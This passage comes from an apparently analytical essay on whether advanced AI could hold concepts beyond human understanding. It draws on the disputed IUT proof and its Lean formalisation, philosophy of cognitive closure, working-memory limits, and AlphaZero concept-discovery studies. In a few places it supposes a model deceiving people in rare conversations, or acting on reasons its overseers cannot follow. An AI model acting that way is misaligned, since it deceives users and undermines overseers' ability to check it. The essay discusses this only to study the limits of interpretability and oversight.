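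Project LANA, run from ZEN University in Japan, aims to settle the matter by rewriting the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two of its members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had already led a group that put a difficult modern proof into Lean in a year and a half, after a challenge from Scholze. Kedlaya joined believing that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix reported came from a miscommunication and that the status of the proof was open. Hoshi, who had attended the 2018 meeting, taught the team.

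In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Hoshi reported that after more than a year of discussions, with "bootcamps" in four countries, many team members still felt there was an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Topaz said in the same document that the team could now state the difficult point precisely enough for Lean but couldn't get past it. The team published an interim report in July 2026. According to the summary in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the members suspend judgment on whether the wall is a gap in the proof or in their own understanding.

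The interim report partly supports both sides. A reader quotes it at length under *Various and Sundry* (2026), a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their conversion rates are inconsistent and that repairing them would ruin the bound. But as LANA understands Mochizuki's argument, it doesn't use those conversions. It relies on a different compatibility, which LANA calls "not manifestly false" but can't prove. Woit, who calls his own view non-expert, concludes that the journal published a proof with a gap, in the place Scholze and Stix had identified. That seems right about the published text. If a dozen willing specialists can't complete a step after a year with an insider, the published proof doesn't contain it, though someone might still be able to supply it.

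Mochizuki thinks he can formalize the disputed step in Lean. His group is writing its own code, which he says already records the logic of the last part of that step. But the code isn't public, and he describes it as skeletal and still early in the first of five stages. Skeletal code of this kind assumes large parts of the theory without proving them. It can show that the conclusion follows if those parts work as claimed, but critics doubt that they can.

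Meanwhile, someone else may have proved the conjecture. In early December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and many other results with heavy use of the company's AI model Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he said that the key had been finding "the right definition". Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026) describes the first release as 41 Lean files that state the results, with placeholders for the proofs. A proof by this route would establish abc but wouldn't show whether Mochizuki's IUT argument works, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

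### Hard or empty?

Premise 1 says that others can only partly grasp some experts' concepts, however well they are explained. Mochizuki's claimed proof supports this only if there was something to grasp. If there was, it is strong evidence, because the audience consisted of leading experts and the effort was enormous. But if Scholze and Stix are right, the experts failed to follow the step because it doesn't work, not because their understanding fell short.

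Mochizuki's own account doesn't help the argument much either. He maintains that the logic of the disputed part is "very simple and elementary", and that mathematicians go wrong because they haven't studied the papers in detail and aren't used to thinking in terms of his constructions. These explanations concern a lack of time and familiarity, but premise 2 is about ability, which neither side claims Scholze lacks.

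The experts failed to grasp only part of the theory. Scholze and Stix could say what the main objects were, and by their account Mochizuki agreed that they understood the substantial mathematical content. LANA's members can state the missing compatibility exactly. On the four tests, these experts can recognise the concepts and work with many of them, but can't explain why the corollary follows or check that it does. They would get the same results whether the step is sound and they don't understand it, or it is faulty and nobody could understand it.

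One way to tell the two apart is to look for a consequence that outsiders can check without accepting the theory. If IUT produced a smaller theorem, surprising but provable by familiar methods, sceptics would have a reason to think that its concepts have real content. Mochizuki has such results from earlier in his career, and Scholze and Stix call one of them "striking", so he can plainly invent such concepts. IUT's main follow-up, a 2022 paper by Mochizuki, Fesenko, Hoshi and two others with explicit numerical estimates, doesn't provide this evidence because it builds on the disputed corollary. Even a proof of abc would add little evidence, because many mathematicians already expected the conjecture to be true.

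Another sign that people have learned a real concept is that they can apply it without its inventor and agree with one another about the results. IUT has users, but its defenders are mostly Mochizuki's collaborators and people close to them. Joshi works more independently, but he and Mochizuki disagree about what the theory needs. LANA was a good test of whether understanding could spread, and so far it hasn't spread to many of LANA's members.

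A complete proof in Lean would be the strongest evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation or patience. People would still have to check that the definitions and the final statement express what they should, as Topaz points out. (If an AI wrote the code, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests.) No such proof of Corollary 3.12 is public. Failure to produce one is weaker evidence against the theory than success would be for it, because a team can't formalise an argument it doesn't understand, even if the argument is correct. Fourteen years after the papers appeared, none of these signs clearly favours the theory. This makes a gap in the proof more likely than a concept too hard for the field, but doesn't prove that there is a gap.

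### An unreadable structure inside a model

Interpretability researchers can run into the same problem. If they find a direction in a model's activations that fits no human concept, it might be a machine-only concept, or it might be an accident of training or of the method that found it. Their inability to name it is not evidence for either explanation.

Researchers have an advantage over LANA because they can delete the direction and measure whether the model gets worse at anything. Scholze and Stix did something similar when they simplified IUT and found that the inequality became empty, but Mochizuki could answer that they had removed the wrong thing, and there was no neutral score to check. Comparing a model's performance before and after the deletion provides one. Researchers can also use the direction to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, which is like deriving a consequence.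 They can ask another team to look for it with a different method, which is like finding an independent user. A direction that passes these tests is probably not empty, even if nobody can say what it means.

A direction that fails is harder to judge. If it matters only in rare situations, deleting it will change nothing on ordinary inputs, and researchers may dismiss it as noise when they should worry about it. They could ask the model to explain the direction, but they would then depend on the model as LANA's members depended on Hoshi, with less reason to trust it. If they instead treat every direction they can't name as an alien concept, they will overstate how much of the model they can't understand.

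## Whether any concept is beyond every human mind

A direction in a model that nobody can name is an alien concept only if no human could ever understand it. Philosophers were arguing about whether such concepts exist long before language models existed. Premise 2, that the shortfall grows with the gap in ability, depends partly on the answer. If people can learn any concept with enough time and help, a more capable mind is ahead of them only in speed and memory, and they can always catch up in principle. But if some concepts are permanently beyond human minds, more time won't let people understand them.

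### Minds with blind spots

*Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), by the philosopher Colin McGinn, makes the best-known case for permanent limits on what people can understand. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as what an electron is. Human brains evolved too, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that they can grasp everything.

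His own example is the link between the brain and consciousness. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those depend on the brain, and he thinks studying the brain from outside won't reveal the link either. He believes an ordinary natural explanation exists but humans can't reach it. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't. In *The end of science?*, a reply to both men, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) write that Chomsky considers the existence of such limits a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

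The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who also believed in such limits, wrote in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, that people are either not smart enough to explain consciousness or "smart in the wrong way", and that the two may amount to the same thing. The difference matters for premise 2, however. If people aren't smart enough, the shortfall should grow as models get smarter. If they are smart in the wrong way, a model no more capable than a human could have alien concepts, and a far more capable one that thinks much as people do might have none.

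Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that people can have good reason to believe in facts they could never state, such as what echolocation is like for a bat. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine and who could never understand general relativity. A philosopher among them who said that nothing lay beyond their concepts would be wrong, and ordinary adults may be in the same position. These people are a better comparison than a monkey because they can talk, reason and ask questions.

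Nagel was partly answering Donald Davidson, who doubted in 1974 that the idea of an untranslatable set of concepts makes sense. Davidson argued that an interpreter has reason to treat a stream of noises as speech only if she can match much of it to things she believes. If she can match most of it, she can describe the remaining differences in her own words.

With AI models, however, researchers can get evidence without translation, by deleting a direction and checking whether the model gets worse at something. Davidson's point about overlap is stronger. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share most of their concepts with people, and people could use the shared concepts to describe the rest at least roughly. People are therefore more likely to understand those other concepts partly than not at all.

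### What paper and language add

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) replied that McGinn had considered only the naked brain. Nobody is born able to do long division, and most people can't do much of it in their heads, but they can do it with pencil and paper. Dennett also thought the monkey was a poor example. It doesn't understand what an electron is, but it doesn't understand the question either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". He asked for a real creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could never understand the answer.

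McGinn's only example was an imaginary mind that can form ideas solely by copying what it perceives. It would notice that ice melts and wonder why, but could never think of atoms. Human children are often in a similar position, as McGinn says, but they grow out of it. Dennett agreed that some things may forever defy human understanding, but complained that McGinn had decided consciousness was one of them without looking at what science had to offer.

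Dennett also asked why, if people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, as Chomsky and Fodor both say, they couldn't understand the sentences that state the solution to a mystery. But a person can follow the grammar of a sentence without grasping the concepts in it. Mochizuki's papers consist of grammatical sentences, and many excellent mathematicians have read them without being able to tell whether they contain a proof.

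Boudry and colleagues develop Dennett's reply. They imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Human brains have hardly changed since, but people came to understand it with the help of mathematics, instruments and the work of earlier generations. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that each step in science may take more effort than the last, but that further progress will never become impossible. They accept, however, that science may eventually produce some theories that nobody can grasp.

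The history of science is weaker evidence than it looks, because it records only the concepts that people reached, and nobody can list the ones they missed. Boudry and colleagues want believers in closure to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help. Nobody could show either that or the opposite claim, that some combination will always help.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry separate two ways people can fail to understand something. People may be unable to find a true theory, or they may find it and still have no intuitive feel for it. Mathematicians know that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but probably none of them can picture one. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, and many say it makes no sense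 to them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, which is mostly about bafflement, supports only the claim that people lack an intuitive feel for some things. They add that this doesn't prove that people can find every true theory.

For interpretability, having no theory of a model would be much worse than having one without an intuition for it. Someone with an accurate theory can apply it to new cases and check claims made with it, even if it always seems strange.

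### Calculus for a cat

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz applies the argument from other species to AI in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022). He writes that people don't expect to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why they should then expect machines to be able to explain things to them.

Schwartz's main example is symmetry. In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same, such as doing an experiment tomorrow instead of today. Schwartz thinks symmetries matter largely because they make physics simpler for people. Electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity. Symmetries may be less useful to a machine that can handle physics without that simplification, and the machine may have concepts "even more powerful than symmetries" that people can never understand.

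He gives no example of such a concept, though he does point to neural networks that identify particles better than physicists' own measures do. Symmetry helps make up for weak memory, but it also lets any learner apply what it found in one situation to new ones, so it should be useful to a machine as well.

Schwartz estimates the distance between minds by counting connections. He gives a honeybee about a billion synapses, a cat 10 trillion and a human 100 trillion. PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, had 540 billion parameters, and such models were growing about tenfold a year, so he expected them to pass the human figure within a few years. But a cat has a tenth as many connections as a human on this scale, and cats can't learn calculus at all. The count evidently misses something important that people have and cats lack, perhaps language. An AI with a thousand times as many connections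 as a person might therefore surpass people in the way that people surpass cats, or it might only think faster.

Schwartz was answering Krenn and colleagues (2022). In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, they proposed that a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer it to a human expert. In their test, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and student separately. The teacher passes if the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality.

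So far, the claim is only that successful teaching is enough to show understanding. Krenn and colleagues go further and say that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it. They believe this should always be possible, even for ideas far beyond what experts now know. Their test can't establish that claim, because when a student fails to learn, the fault may lie with either the student or the teacher. Making teachability part of the definition of understanding wouldn't make a model any safer, because the model could still act on a concept that no human can learn.

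Schwartz compares their idea to a saying often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. He objects that "a Nobel Laureate and a child have identical cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales". If so, success in teaching children is little evidence about teaching across a much larger gap.

But the same remark undermines the argument that begins with a leading physicist and her friend. If the laureate and the child have the same capacity, the child's failure to learn something must have another cause, such as the twenty years of study she hasn't yet had. In that case her failure isn't evidence about the effect of a difference in capacity, so nobody can extrapolate from it to AI. Someone could reply that people do differ enough in ability for it to matter. They would then need evidence that the shortfall among people depends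 on ability, and the physics courses and Collins's astronomers provided little.

Schwartz can avoid this problem because his own argument starts from the cat. But a cat can't ask a question, read an answer or write anything down, so what it fails to learn may show only the limits of a mind without language.

### Could a person with paper understand any program?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), by contrast, the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. In an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, he said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery".

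Deutsch argues by analogy with computers. An adding machine can do only a few things, but a universal computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time. He thinks the ability to explain things has a similar threshold and that people have crossed it. More capable beings might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for that with computers of their own. He considers the claim that such beings could understand things people never could, even with this help, no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

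It is tempting to turn this analogy into a proof:

1. A small set of simple operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving along a tape, is enough to run any program.
2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out those operations.
3. An AI model is a program.
4. So a person with enough paper and time could carry out everything that an AI model does.
5. So a person could understand anything that an AI model understands.

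The first four steps are sound, though the calculation would take a person impractically long. PaLM needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 540 billion parameters to produce a single word or part of a word. At ten seconds per pair, a person who never slept would need about 170,000 years.

Step 5 doesn't follow even with unlimited time. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating characters, without knowing any Chinese. Likewise, a clerk who worked through a chess program by hand would write down winning moves without needing to know that they were chess moves. She couldn't recognise the program's concepts in a new position or say why they work, and she would have to repeat the whole calculation to find the next move. Some of Searle's critics would say that the clerk and her paper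 together understand chess. Even if they do, an overseer who wants to know whether a model is lying needs to understand the answer herself.

Interpretability researchers are already in the clerk's position. They can compute a network's output for any input and still not understand the network, which is why interpretability research is needed.

Krenn and colleagues accept this distinction. Following the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, they also count a machine as understanding a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context. The clerk, who can only calculate exactly, does not meet this standard.

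Krenn himself was later in much the same position. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes an AI system that Krenn and two physicists used to design gravitational-wave detectors. It found more than a dozen designs that are, in theory, more sensitive than those of human experts. The team could calculate how the designs behave, but after half a year of analysis still couldn't explain why they work. Krenn and Champion are now unsure whether people will ever fully understand a superhuman system's solutions the way the system does.

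Half a year of work by a small team is weak evidence of a limit in principle, and Krenn's earlier work shows how much the form of an answer matters. His group usually needed weeks to understand a computer-designed quantum experiment. In 2021 they introduced Theseus, a program that draws its designs as graphs and removes the unnecessary parts. They could then usually see at once why a design worked, and in one case they extended the idea to a more general kind of experiment.

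Deutsch thinks people create explanations and use computers for the routine work. He doesn't say that simulating something is the same as understanding it, so the universality of computation isn't enough to prove that people are universal explainers. A proof would also have to show that everything a program does has an explanation that fits into a human mind.

### Four variables at once

According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, young adults can hold only three to five meaningful items in their central memory store at a time. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that the number of items matters less than how many of them a person must relate to one another at once.

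Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested people with graphs of statistical interactions. If a drug works better in old patients than in young ones, the drug and age have a two-way interaction. If the age difference appears only in women, the interaction is three-way, and if it appears only in women who don't smoke, it is four-way. People can't easily split such a pattern into smaller tasks, because each variable changes what the others do. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance.

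Five variables with two values each have only 32 combinations, and the participants had the graphs in front of them, so a lack of storage doesn't explain their failure. Dennett's pencil and paper would therefore be enough only if people also used them to reorganise the problem. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that confidence fell along with performance. It also warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Someone reviewing a model's reasons for an action could do the same, and approve a simpler reason than the one the model acted on.

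The usual reply is that people get around the limit by chunking, as chess masters do with groups of pieces. Halford, Wilson and Phillips agree that chunking reduces the mental load, but say that it hides some of the relations inside the chunk. For example, combining distance and time into a single number, speed, lets a driver think about how speed, slope and cargo weight affect fuel use. But she can't tell whether speed rose because the distance was longer or the time was shorter unless she separates the two again.

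Notation does much the same on paper. James Clerk Maxwell first wrote his theory of electromagnetism as 20 equations, and physicists now write it as four. Schwartz mentions Feynman diagrams, which turn long calculations about particles into simple drawings, and calls the value of good notation "incalculable". He takes people's need for such tools as a sign of their limits, but the tools also show how much people can understand despite those limits.

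Chunking works only if parts of a problem can be replaced by short summaries. The driver can forget about distance and time because she only needs to know her speed. Some patterns have no such summary. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables has to cover about a million combinations, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible rules. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the full list of answers.

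But a model couldn't learn a rule like that from examples either, because it couldn't work out the remaining answers from the ones it had seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that models handle new cases only to the extent that they have learned some regularity, which allows a shorter description. A concept that a model can apply to new cases must therefore be simpler than a bare list of answers. It could still be far too complicated for a person, since a rule that takes a billion numbers to write down may be very short compared with the list it replaces. A short description can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand.

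If any concepts are beyond every human mind, they are probably regular enough for a network to learn, but have too many interacting parts for a person to relate and cannot be divided into chunks. It would be very hard to prove that a model has such a concept, because someone might later find a way to divide it into chunks that people can understand.

### Strong and weak explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a strong and a weak principle of explanatory optimism. Under the strong principle, humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour; under the weak one, they can understand most of it. Both apply only to intelligences whose knowledge implicitly contains explanations and falls within some "explanatory complexity class".

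Nobody has yet defined that class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope to show that an intelligence of a given class can understand every other intelligence in that class, much as any universal computer can simulate any other in the theory of computation. Computer scientists can prove such results because they have an exact definition of a computer, but there is no comparable definition of an explainer. The definition of the class also can't depend on what people happen to understand. If the class simply contains every intelligence that humans can understand, the principle is true, but we can't use it to work out whether humans could understand a new model.

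The weak principle also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that people can explain. By that measure, researchers could understand 99.9% of what a model does and still miss the one conversation in 10,000 in which it deceives someone. The weak principle could therefore be true of a model that is dangerous for reasons nobody understands.

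Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave proving either version of the principle to philosophers and complexity theorists. They think that if someone disproved even the weak version, researchers who try to explain the inner mechanisms of neural networks should consider working on something else.

A proof of the strong principle would rule out alien concepts, but people might still be unable to understand some concepts in practice, because the principle assumes people have enough time, memory aids and good, concise explanations.

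## Chess players learning from endgame databases and AlphaZero

Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, so chess players have had decades to learn from something stronger than themselves. They can study an endgame database, which lists the perfect move in every possible position with a few given pieces but contains no concepts. They can also learn from AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess only by playing against itself. Researchers have found concepts inside AlphaZero, some of them apparently new to people, and have tried to teach these to four of the world's best players.

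### Perfect moves without reasons

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories took a program to a conference in Toronto that played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, explain that Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending and had the computer work backwards instead. Such a program starts from positions where the outcome is settled, works out which positions lead to them with best play, then which positions lead to those, and so on. Thompson's program produced a table of four million positions with a move for each.

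With best play the queen wins from nearly all of these positions, and chess masters thought they knew how to do it. At the conference, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, took the queen against the program. Every position they faced was a win for them, but they couldn't win even after many attempts. Players learn that the defender must never separate the king from the rook, but the program did so repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but Thompson could only tell them that the moves were in the table.

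Thompson's table is as transparent as a program can be, since anyone can read any entry and the table contains nothing else. But a reader who looks up one position learns one move, which helps little with the next position. Someone who memorised one entry a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23 years to memorise them all.

People can do better than that by looking for patterns. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Thompson's program within 50 moves, from a position where perfect play needs 31. He lost the bet, studied the ending, and won a rematch on the fiftieth move.

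The ending with two bishops against a knight is harder. Since 1851, players had believed that the defender could draw by keeping the knight near a corner with the king beside it. Thompson's 1983 database for this ending showed that the bishops win from almost every position, although it can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, a leading English endgame expert, tried to master the ending from the database in an experiment with Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, but had limited success. He could look up the right move in any position, but the database didn't provide the intermediate aims, such as where to drive the knight first, that would let a player find the move without the database.

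Other people then did some of that work. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman studied published computer analysis of the ending during the break and then beat Speelman. He was an exception, since databases had hardly affected how grandmasters played. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn explained more than twenty database endings in a trilogy of books.

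An endgame database doesn't use concepts, so its baffling moves aren't examples of alien concepts. It lists a move because an exhaustive search found no better alternative. Some of these moves may have no explanation much shorter than the search itself, in which case even a far more intelligent being would have nothing more to understand than Berliner and Day did. The databases do show that people can see everything inside a system and still be unable to predict its move in the next position without looking it up.

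### The human window

Michie thought the trouble with Thompson's program was the form of its knowledge. A program can avoid calculation by storing answers, as a database does, or avoid storage by calculating, as a conventional chess program does when it searches through millions of continuations. Someone who wants an explanation gets too little information from a database to be useful, and could get the whole search from a searching program, which is far too much. Between these extremes is a narrow band, which Michie and Johnston call the "human window", where the amounts of memory and calculation are both on a human scale. They estimate that the brain can make about 18 elementary decisions a second and hold about seven items in short-term memory.

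Michie and Johnston worried more about control than about chess. If an air traffic system suddenly sends every East Coast flight to Dallas, its supervisors need to know whether it has found a clever solution or broken down, much as Berliner and Day might have wondered about the wandering rook. Michie and Johnston wanted designers to accept worse performance in return for programs that people could follow, but AI developers have mostly chosen better performance instead.

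A program can use any internal method, as long as it can explain itself in a form that fits the window. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) points out that intelligibility in Michie's sense depends on the machine, the message and the person receiving it. The same ending could be outside the window when presented as a table but inside it when presented as a page of rules. Michie also graded learning programs by what they can pass on. A "weak" program only gets better at its task, a "strong" one can also express what it has learned in a form that people understand, and an "ultra-strong" one can teach people to do the task better.

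Teaching can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports trials in which people learned simple two-player games, some with the help of rules that a program had learned. People given these rules did significantly better than people who taught themselves when the rules were simple enough, but significantly worse when the rules were too complex. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes two limits that may account for this. An explanation harms learners if they have to search through more possibilities than working memory can hold, and it doesn't help them if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem without it. An overseer may therefore be worse off with an explanation they can't follow than with no explanation.

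### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search then uses these estimates to explore the most promising continuations, examining far fewer than a conventional program does.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. This makes it a better test of whether an AI develops human concepts on its own than a language model, which learns from human writing and could hardly avoid picking them up. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They argued that faithful explanations of strong networks would be of limited use to people if those networks had nothing in common with human thinking.

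Conventional chess programs contain formulas for many human concepts, from simple ones such as a passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns to stop it, to more complicated ones such as king safety. McGrath and colleagues used these formulas to calculate the value of each concept in many positions, then trained linear probes to predict those values from AlphaZero's activations. They did this for each block of layers and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

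The probes could predict many of the concepts, often more accurately from the activations than from a plain description of the board, which suggests that the network computes these concepts itself. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility, the freedom of the pieces to move, became important later. A second training run developed in a very similar way. Some human chess concepts seem to come from the game and not only from human minds, so anything that learns to play well is likely to learn them.

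This counts somewhat against premise 3, the forecast that far more capable models will rely on concepts remote from human ones. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, yet much of what it represents is familiar to human players. But the probes recovered many concepts only partly. Like other probes, they can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves, or find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

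Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less overlap with human concepts in another network, a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". Another possible explanation is that the later layers have already used the human concepts, which no longer have to be kept in a form that a probe can read because all that remains is to choose a move. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that stranger concepts have replaced the human ones.

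### How to find a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find the concepts that probes would miss. They started from AlphaZero's choices. In any position its search settles on one line of play, a sequence of moves by both sides, and rejects others. If it has a reason for this, such as giving its pieces more room, some quantity in the activations should be higher all the way along the chosen line than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues look for the simplest quantity that fits:

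$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for the rejected line. The concept vector $v$ gives each activation a weight, and $v \cdot z$ is the weighted total, or score. The term $\lVert v\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the weights. Keeping that sum small pushes most weights to zero, so the vector leaves out whatever it doesn't need. (As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the chosen line has to win by some minimum margin for the answer to mean anything.)

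For example, in a network with only three activations, the chosen line's activations might exceed the rejected line's by (1, 2, −1) at the first of two steps and by (−1, 2, 1) at the second. Only the middle activation is higher both times. If the margin has to be at least 1, the best vector is (0, 0.5, 0), which ignores the other two.

If AlphaZero's plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also compare the chosen line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, so fewer vectors fit by chance.

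To find positions where AlphaZero might be using an unusual concept, the researchers compared two versions of it and kept the positions where the two chose different moves. The versions were only 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. If a concept explains the stronger version's choice, AlphaZero therefore probably learned it late in training.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran about 17,000 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The difference was about 3% in layer 23, where the network chooses moves, so they searched those two layers. The number of directions is only a rough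 measure of the number of concepts.

Once researchers have a vector, they can look for other positions where it also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. These positions serve as puzzles that share a concept, even though nobody has named it.

### Two filters

This method produces many vectors. Some represent concepts people already have, and others fit only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove both kinds.

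One filter tests whether a concept can be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The student is the latest version that picks the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. It trains on some of the puzzles and then tries the others. If it agrees with the finished AlphaZero on these more often than it did before training, it has learned something that applies to new puzzles. For the concepts that passed, students trained for 50 rounds on a small set of puzzles and then played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training.

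The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that 97.6% of the candidates dropped out at this stage. The paper gives this figure together with the rule for choosing a student, so it isn't clear how many candidates dropped out because a student tried to learn them and failed.

The other filter tests whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues try to rebuild the vector $v$ from the $k$ main directions in the activations for human games, $u_1^{h}, \dots, u_k^{h}$, and then from the $k$ main directions for AlphaZero's games, $u_1^{a}, \dots, u_k^{a}$. They compare the errors:

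$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The weights $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are chosen to minimize each error. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games provide better material for rebuilding the concept than human games do. A concept had to score above zero for every value of $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

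The novelty filter measures what grandmasters play, which isn't quite the same as what they understand. A player may know an idea well but avoid it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate in a timed game. Relatedly, Schut and colleagues mention that AlphaZero looks for the best move, while people also try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses or lack of time.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

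Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters: Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion in 2024. Each got three or four concepts that none of the others had, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They solved puzzles without help in phase 1, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines in phase 2, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts in phase 3. Counting repeats, each saw 36 to 48 puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

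A puzzle for one of the concepts shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, where it attacks a knight. Black drives the bishop away with a pawn, and it retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it seems to achieve nothing. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

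In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster called the preparatory move useful but said the pawn advance "is not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3.

The overall results were as follows. The study doesn't say which grandmaster is which.

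| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or seven out of 16, but the journal version lists only 15 puzzles. By either count, all four grandmasters improved, and their combined share of correct answers rose from a quarter to almost half.

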